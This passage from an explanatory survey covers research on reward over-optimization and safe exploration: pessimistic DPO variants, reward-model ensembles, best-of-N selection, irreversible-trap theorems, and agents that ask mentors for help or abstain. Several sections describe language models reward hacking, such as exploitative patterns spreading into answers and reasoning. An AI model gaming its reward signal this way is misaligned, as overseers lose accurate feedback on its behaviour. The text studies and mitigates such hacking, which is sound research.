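The reward model has now disappeared from the calculation. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same relation between r and π. It minimizes

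L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer in each pair and y⁻ the rejected one. VPO adds one term to it:

online: L(π) + αβ × average over π_cal of log π(y|x)

offline: L(π) − αβ × average over π_cal of log π(y|x)

The online version moves probability away from the calibration policy's answers, while the offline version moves it toward them. If the calibration policy is π_ref, the offline term penalizes moving away from the original model. Cen and colleagues note that it resembles conservative Q-learning.

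Their guarantees assume that the true reward is linear in d known features. Online, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Offline, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons if the data cover the optimal policy's answers. These rates match those of methods with explicit confidence bounds, but the constants are large. The online constant contains exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. The offline bound also grows if the *learned* policy's answers differ from the calibration answers in ways that the data cover poorly, so it depends on broader coverage than the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration does.

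The offline experiment used multiple-choice science questions and three language models. Models trained with ordinary DPO became markedly less accurate after 1,000 steps, whereas the accuracy of those trained with VPO held steady. The online evidence is weaker. Cen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, with another model judging new answers between rounds. The table shows how often the trained model's answers then beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, after correcting for length.

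| Round | DPO | VPO with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% |

VPO was two points ahead after the first round, but the lead was gone by the second. If exploration helped, it only made the model improve sooner. In a separate summarization test, the version with exploration had a more erratic win rate during training but beat online DPO by the end. Its advantage was clearer with the larger of two values of α.

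*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) independently proposed a similar bonus as a one-line change to online DPO. The method's guarantee holds even if sampling from the initial model would rarely or never produce good answers. In a small experiment, the method matched other versions of DPO using significantly fewer human preferences. Cen and colleagues interpret it as VPO with a different calibration policy.

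### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

The more common way to be pessimistic about a reward is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coste and colleagues tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking.

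Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Let r be uncertain, with E denoting the average over its possible values. The language model should then train on one of these scores:

optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The optimistic score comes from treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is good and averaging that probability over the possible rewards. The pessimistic score comes from imagining an adversary who may shift the beliefs about r toward low values but pays for each shift. Both start from the same beliefs, so the uncertainty alone doesn't determine the sign. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two scores are exactly

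μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β

For a normal distribution, β therefore determines the weight on the variance, so the designer doesn't need to tune it separately. The pessimistic score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.60 and the variance is 0.71.

| β | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/2β |
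|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.68 | −1.18 |

The variance formula works well for large β. For small β it can give too low a value, such as the −1.18 in the last row, which is below all ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, which reveal little about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper has no experiments, so it is still unclear whether the theoretical weight beats a tuned one.

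*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales the reward down in proportion to both the agent's uncertainty about values and the uncertainty in the human preferences themselves. Unlike subtracting a penalty, this moves a negative reward up toward zero, so uncertainty makes a bad outcome look better unless the designer keeps all rewards positive.

### Choosing among sampled answers

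Over-optimization can happen without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a good answer, but also that it includes one the reward model badly overrates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out this trade-off. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's answers. Let C measure coverage, here the average number of times likelier a good policy is than the language model to give the good policy's answers. If the language model is right 10% of the time, and the good policy gives the same correct answers and no others, C is 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most

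C/N + ε√N

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, and the second is the loss from the reward model's errors on rare answers. An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples can have an error of 100ε and still add only ε² to the average squared error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.20 for N = 100, 0.33 for N = 1,000 and 1.0 for N = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. The best N here is about 160, but a designer can't calculate it without knowing C and ε.

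Their alternative gives each answer the probability

π_ref(y|x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an answer grows in a straight line with its score. With β = 0.1, no answer can become more than about eleven times as likely as it was. Under the usual KL penalty with the same β, an answer can become up to about 22,000 times as likely, because its probability grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reward model gives a top score to one terrible answer that the language model writes once in a million times. The KL penalty can let that answer through about 2% of the time, while the straight-line rule keeps it below one in 90,000.

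With a suitable β, this method's shortfall is on the order of ε√C, about 0.03 in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. They tested the method on school mathematics problems with four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer.

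| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks partly explain these results. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

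Their method penalizes all rare answers, even those the reward model can judge. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative and prefer their own penalty, described earlier, which is based on the reward model's features. They also tested whether a predictor trained only on school mathematics still helps on other tasks. Each cell below shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
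|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was so unreliable there that giving its scores any weight made the results worse. Even on school mathematics, using the penalty alone came within a point of combining it with the reward model at N = 512.

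Part of this success may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer ignored the required format for the final number. Where correct answers don't share a recognizable format, typicality may be a weaker guide.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

An ensemble detects only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each reward model's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.1. The members' scores will typically differ by about 0.1, while their average is off by about 1. Adding more members averages out the individual parts but does not reduce the shared part.

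Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons tended to favour long answers, the models will all agree in overrating length. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but can share failure modes. Taking the minimum score sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

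A related weakness of penalizing unusual answers is that it misses common faults. If the language model is already wordy, wordy answers are typical, so the penalty doesn't apply to them. A bad habit that spreads during training also becomes familiar, so a predictor that keeps training on the model's latest answers would soon stop flagging it.

Some recent methods therefore target the bias itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each reward from a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress misleading cues such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimization than with strong alternatives.

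*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious patterns in a language model's answers during training and adds a penalty for each one it finds. Without these penalties, patterns that raised the reward model's scores spread to most answers, and even to the language model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not prevent the hacking, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A designer who checked only that accuracy would not have detected the hacking before or after retraining. The evolving penalties worked better, but they can target a pattern only once it has appeared in the answers.

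## Irreversible mistakes: what exploration cannot achieve

An agent faces two buttons that it has never pressed. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other gives 0 forever, and nothing the agent does after the first press can change which reward it gets. Marcus Hutter described this case in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

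No value of the novelty weight λ helps here, because the buttons have the same estimated value and the same u, and so get the same score. Suppose the agent presses the left button with probability p. Over T steps, it loses pT on average if the left button is bad, and (1 − p)T if the right one is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so with T = 10,000 no rule can guarantee an expected loss below 5,000. On two ordinary slot machines that pay 1 and 0, UCB1 would lose fewer than 80 in the same number of steps, because it can go back to the better machine after trying the worse one.

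### Assuming that the agent can always go back

Most of the theory excludes such problems by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other, which R-max also needs to be useful. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, defines this through the *diameter* D, the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart, by the fastest route. A problem is *communicating* if D is finite, which it is not in Heaven or Hell. In a communicating problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a single wrong move loses the agent at most about D in reward, since it can get back in about D steps.

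The assumption makes strong guarantees possible. Boone gives an algorithm whose regret on any communicating problem grows only as K log T, where K is the smallest constant that any algorithm with consistently low regret can achieve. Resets have much the same effect as a finite diameter. If every episode lasts 100 steps, pressing the wrong button affects at most 100 steps, and the agent presses the other one next time.

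An optimistic agent can do badly even when a problem breaks the assumption harmlessly, for example when the designer's list of states includes some that the agent can't reach. The agent gives these unvisited states a high value, so it may keep looking for them. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report that the regret of existing optimistic algorithms can grow linearly with T in such problems. Their algorithm reduces the growth to about √T. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic growth in these problems without first suffering linear regret for a number of steps that is exponential in the problem's parameters.

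Other researchers allow traps but relax the standard of success. Hutter proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, so that pressing the bad button counts as one mistake. He considered this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. He called an agent *asymptotically optimal* if its share of wrong decisions goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell counts as successful by this kind of standard, since every action there is equally good. They point out that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

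### Why trying everything is fatal

Even this lenient standard demands a dangerous amount of exploration, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They use a version of it based on value. Let V be the discounted future reward that the agent can expect after its history so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V* be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

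V* − V → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. This includes environments with traps, without resets and with rules that change over time. *Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time goes to zero.

The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. The agent may get the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but it never reaches a point from which near-maximal rewards continue forever.

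Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible as long as the agent keeps encountering some recognizable situation in which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with probability at least ε > 0. So the agent is eventually destroyed unless it loses the ability to destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it presses a red button three times and never again, although it often passes the button. A second environment could match the real one until the fourth press and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out. In it, the best policy has a value of 1 whenever the agent passes the button, but the agent's own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which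 contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning works for any number of presses and, by induction, for plans of any length. The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

If each attempt at a plan has a chance of at least ε > 0 of destroying the agent, the agent survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after a thousand attempts and about 0.005% after ten thousand. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, because it then covers only opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

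Exploring less and less often does not stop an agent from eventually trying a dangerous plan. An agent that tries a plan with probability 1/t at step t will try it only about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but the expected number of tries grows without limit. Two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review explore for information gain, and do so less often as less remains to learn, but all three still try everything infinitely often. UCB1's slowly rising bonus would also keep sending an agent back to a dangerous action.

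One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. He never tried, so he was not asymptotically optimal by the definition above.

The theorem sets no timescale, so "eventually" may be very far off. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated" because a person or an autopilot in that condition would have lost much of its ability to act. But the term also covers harmless cases, such as when an engineer puts a fence along the only cliff.

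The theorem also depends heavily on the demand for success in *every* computable environment. That demand forces the agent to take seriously a world in which jumping off a cliff hurts a thousand times and then leads to paradise. An agent whose designers rule out such worlds doesn't have to explore as much. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to ask for asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't show that all exploration is fatal. It also doesn't make it any safer to assume a communicating world. Cohen and colleagues note that algorithms designed for one kind of noise often do only slightly worse with another, but algorithms that assume every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one isn't.

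### A Bayesian agent can stop exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only maximizes expected reward under its beliefs. AIXI, an idealized agent that does this over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may permanently stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a small example of this.

Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 never pays, and

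1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2))

to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The chance that action 1 pays from the very beginning is therefore 1/4. The agent discounts the future by 10% per step, and values are again on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 that it can collect forever. Otherwise it loses the first step's reward and goes back to action 0. The value of this plan is

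0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so trying action 1 is better than never exploring.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the remaining 1/103 meant an immediate success, another try would be worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The same limit applies to any later step, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 begins to pay at step 5,000, the agent will miss half the available reward for the rest of its existence. But it has also stopped taking risks for a prize that probably isn't there.

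In this example, another try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11. An agent that discounts by 0.1% per step needs a chance of only about 1 in 1,000, so it would eventually try again. Danger raises the threshold. If the first try also carried a 40% risk of ending all reward, its value would drop from 0.5875 to about 0.35, and the agent would do better to avoid action 1.

A Bayesian agent can weigh the risk of a trap against the chance of a prize, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do. How well it does this depends on its initial beliefs. If it wrongly believes cliffs are safe, it may jump. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if it considers both buttons equally likely to lead to Heaven, it has no reason to prefer either. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor instead.

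### Losses without a limit

A mistake can also be irreparable because of its size. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), earlier guarantees for safe learning without outside help relied on a policy known to be safe by some margin, periodic resets and the agent's ability to observe safety costs. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces these assumptions with the option of doing nothing.

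Their agent learned a policy in training and is now deployed. In each round it receives an input x, a list of n numbers drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It can *commit* (follow the trained policy) or *abstain* for a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1, but there is no limit on how negative it can be. The point x = 0 represents a completely familiar input, where committing has a positive expected reward, and the distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar an input is. The expected reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what reward it would have received for committing.

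Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Here that can be ruinous. Suppose committing pays 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that commits in the first round without considering the input has an expected regret of at least

L × (average of ‖x‖) − 1

and this is infinite if the average distance is infinite. For example, let L = 1 and let the chance of a distance of d or more be 1/d, for every d from 1 upward. Distances between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to the average, and so do distances between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on without end. Any actual loss is finite, but the expected loss isn't.

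Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing blindly doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about the rewards while abstaining. Committing with a small fixed probability doesn't help either. The agent has to consider the distance before committing. However, the argument requires very distant inputs to be fairly common, so it fails for a normal distribution, whose average distance is finite.

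The option of abstaining doesn't solve the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Committing always pays 1 in a good world and 1 − LT in a bad one, and the agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits. An agent that never commits loses T in the good world, while one that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the bad one. With L = 1 and a thousand rounds, these losses are 1,000 and 999. Choosing at random only spreads the risk between the two worlds, so no algorithm can guarantee *sublinear* regret, meaning regret whose average per round goes to zero.

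### Exploring inside a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a distance of ln T from familiar situations, where T is the number of rounds. This radius is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. The reward falls by at most L per unit of distance, so a try near the edge loses at most about L ln T in expectation, which the agent can tolerate over T rounds.

The algorithm divides the trusted region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each. It then follows these rules:

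- Outside the region, always abstain.
- Inside it, commit unless average reward + confidence margin + allowance for variation within the bin is below zero.

The confidence margin for a bin shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of tries in that bin. Inside the region, the agent is therefore optimistic, with a positive λ, and gives every untried bin a chance. Outside the region, it behaves as if the novelty penalty were infinite. The two rules measure novelty differently, so a bin with few tries attracts the agent as long as it is close to familiar bins.

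Leaving out constants, expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent may miss by always abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T, but the first gets much worse as the number of dimensions rises. The table ignores the logarithm, which makes matters worse still.

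| Dimensions (n) | Growth of the first term | Rounds needed to halve it per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.67 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | T^0.75 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | T^0.92 | 4,096 times as many |
| 100 | T^0.99 | 5 × 10³⁰ times as many |

An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per round, so the bound is useful only when it is below 1. Even in one dimension, with L + σ² and the missing constants all equal to 1, the first term doesn't drop below 1 per round until about 25 million rounds. The theorem shows that cautious learning without a mentor is possible in principle, but it guarantees little for a system that takes in images or text.

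Simulations in one dimension gave better results than the bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut ran up to 500,000 rounds in which the average reward for committing was 1 − |x|, so the agent should commit only when |x| < 1. With normally distributed inputs, a standard algorithm built on UCB1 did well without any special caution, because distant inputs almost never came up. With inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, the same algorithm had enormous losses, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. About 5% of the Cauchy inputs fell outside the trusted region. When the reward for committing was 1 everywhere, both algorithms did well. Liaw and Plaut tested no other risk-sensitive method because they found none that fitted their setting.

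### Distance, smoothness and a safe way to abstain

The guarantee requires the agent to know how much its situation differs from familiar ones. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes how hard this can be in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then tested whether methods for detecting unfamiliar situations could be used to decide when to hand control to an expert. An ensemble and other sophisticated detectors did no better than handing over control at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect. The level still looks much like the training levels, even though running to the right no longer gets the agent the coin.

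Rewards must also change smoothly with distance, at a rate L that the algorithm needs to know. In Plaut's example, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, treating size as an ordinary distance is a mistake. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart, but someone would have to know about the jump to design it. Near misses cause the same difficulty. A car that passes within inches of another suffers no damage, although a tiny change in its path would have caused a crash. An agent that learns only from the reward records that pass as a success.

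Finally, abstaining must be safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car in the fast lane can't safely stop. Plaut therefore broadens abstaining to include switching to a fallback policy that is known to be safe. Someone then has to establish that the fallback is safe in the situations that the agent doesn't recognize.

The model makes this easier than it would be in practice, because the next input never depends on what the agent just did, so neither committing nor abstaining can lead into a trap. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only relative to a given number of rounds. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion. In Heaven or Hell, by contrast, once the agent presses the wrong button, a longer run only adds to the loss.

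## Asking for help or declining to act

A mentor who knows which button leads to Heaven solves the Heaven or Hell problem. The agent asks and the mentor presses the right button, so nobody has to try the other one. The agent still needs its uncertainty signal u, but it now uses the signal to decide who should choose the action. If no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act, as in the last section, provided stopping is safe.

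An agent that always asks for help is useless, since the mentor could do the job alone. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that ask less and less as they learn but still eventually do about as well as the mentor, or better.

### Mentee

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves, Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that never experiments on its own. Mentee has beliefs about how the world works and how its mentor behaves. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. When it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action, then learns from what the mentor did and what happened next.

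The probability of asking depends on how much Mentee expects to learn:

P(ask) = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × G(m, k))

The sum runs over every length m ≥ 1 and, for each m, over k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee, k steps ago, expected to gain from handing over control for m steps, and η sets how eager it is to learn. The formula includes these earlier estimates so that Mentee is likely to let the mentor finish a long demonstration once it has begun. The fractions in front add up to 1, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

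Information gain here is the KL distance between Mentee's beliefs before and after the demonstration. For a slot machine that pays either 1 or 0, with every payout rate equally likely at first, the expected gain from one pull is 0.28 bits. After a hundred pulls, half of them successful, the expected gain from the next pull is about 0.007 bits. The expected gain shrinks roughly as 1/n and has a positive weight, like a count-based exploration bonus, but it draws Mentee toward asking rather than trying.

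Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn. If the probability of asking stayed above some fixed level forever, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information, so that probability must go to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict what its own plan and the mentor's would each earn, and it would switch if its own were worse. In the long run, Mentee therefore earns at least as much as its mentor, as long as it discounts the distant future enough.

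The mentor must be trusted to avoid disasters but doesn't have to be good at the task. Cohen and colleagues think it is even better to have a supervisor veto dangerous actions, if the supervisor can recognize them. But a long, dangerous sequence of actions might be so complicated that a person would never carry it out, and the person might still fail to see the danger when an agent begins it.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, dispensers that often gave a reward of 1, and inescapable traps that gave −30 at every step. Each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps, and more than the mentor, which wandered past the dispensers. Mentee asked the mentor for help in about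 6.7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor never made a dangerous mistake.

Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own, it relies on its average expectations, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong generalization could still lead it to destruction.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own choices cautious as well. Their agent ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a fixed number β, between 0 and 1. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. A larger β adds more models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

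Suppose the agent has four world models, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 in the first two, 0.6 in the third and 0 in the fourth. The new plan's average value is about 0.83, so an agent that maximizes expected reward would choose it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 would too, because it considers only the first three models, where the new plan is worth at least 0.6. With β at 0.95 or above, the agent also considers the fourth model and stays with the familiar plan.

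The agent doesn't compute u separately. World models that fit the same history tend to make similar predictions about actions the agent has often taken, but their predictions can differ about anything new, so the worst-case estimate falls most for unfamiliar plans.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor for help if those earnings exceed its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, such as a number between 0 and 2. If the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent asks for help with a probability of 20%. If the worst-case value is 0 whatever the agent does, it always asks.

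The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world μ. The product c_E × w(μ) is its initial probability for an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

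The proof uses that imaginary world. Until E happens, no experience can distinguish it from the real one, so its probability stays a fixed fraction of the real world's. If β is close enough to 1, the imaginary world stays in the agent's set of models, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else, or asks the mentor if it has no better option. The theorem on asymptotic optimality in the last section used the opposite case, a world in which one more press of the red button brings maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to press the button in case that world is real, whereas the pessimist avoids causing E in case the world with zero reward is real.

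The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognize the event. They don't have to describe it or even think of it. In a forum post about the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." He also points out that the theorem covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Taking an action that *eventually* causes it is a different event, which may take far more computation to recognize.

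β may have to be very close to 1. If the agent initially gives the imaginary world a probability of one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.99, the formula guarantees nothing. Designers can lower the required β by first letting the mentor act alone for a while, because this raises the agent's confidence in the true world and therefore in the imaginary one.

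The theorem also applies to harmless and good events. Reaching step 1,000 has never happened before, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would almost certainly have the mentor take that step. Curing a disease for the first time would be another such event. If the agent has to hand over every simple "first", an agent with a very high β will ask the mentor for help very often.

Even so, Cohen and Hutter prove that for any β below 1, the probability of asking goes to zero and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. So a pessimistic agent doesn't just imitate the mentor, although with β close to 1 it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take.

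These results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. They also don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor, and no computer could run the general version of the agent.

### Asking less often when mistakes are permanent

Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In their model, the agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but when the current state is too far from those it has experienced, it asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. They measure regret against the mentor's expected reward, in problems that may contain traps and never reset. As Plaut summarizes the theorem, total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average of each per step goes to zero.

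A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1. If the agent has already asked about a point within distance r of its current one, it copies the mentor's action from there. Otherwise it asks. Any two points it asks about are more than r apart, so it asks at most 1/r + 1 times. Suppose also that the agent loses at most d, counting all later consequences, when it copies an action from a point at distance d. With T = 10,000 steps and r = 0.01, it asks at most 101 times and loses at most 100 in total. If r is set to 1/√T, both bounds grow only as √T.

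The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about copying, which Plaut calls *local generalization*. Under this assumption, what the agent learned in one state carries over to similar ones, less reliably the further apart they are. This assumption has the same weakness as the smoothness assumption in the last section. The theorem also requires the agent to measure these distances perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and it limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Plaut doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use. He takes the theorem as support for the general rule of running an ordinary algorithm and asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

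### Experiments with asking and quitting

The CoinRun experiments tested that rule with real detectors of unfamiliarity. In training, the agent had collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before. If the agent asked for help, an expert took over for the rest of the level. In the baseline, the agent decided at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

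Two simple rules did best, ahead of the novelty detectors. Under one rule, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a probability below some threshold, a sign that it was unsure what to do. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. The second rule doesn't depend on the situation, but the agent is more likely to have asked the longer a level lasts. If the chance is 1% per step, an agent that finishes in 20 steps has an 18% chance of having asked, compared with 87% for one still playing after 200 steps. An agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, so it usually gets help eventually.

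As Plaut notes, this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late. Even the best rules had only moderate success. Plaut suggests repeating the experiment with a fatal wrong goal, which would test safety better.

Asking for help when the top probability is low only makes sense if a low probability means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Plaut and colleagues tested this for 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave an answer a probability of 80%, they were right about 80% of the time. Models further trained for chat were not, and the more capable chat models were no better calibrated. But in both groups, the top probability helped predict whether an answer was right, and it was a better predictor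 in more capable models. That may be enough for deciding when to ask. A model that gives 90% to all its correct answers and 80% to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would separate the two.

Language models that use tools can do more damage than those that only answer questions. Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tested whether telling such models that they may quit makes them safer. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where another language model rates each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Twelve models did every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second only told the model that it could quit at any time. The third told it that it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information to act safely, or didn't know enough to judge what its actions might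 do.

| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
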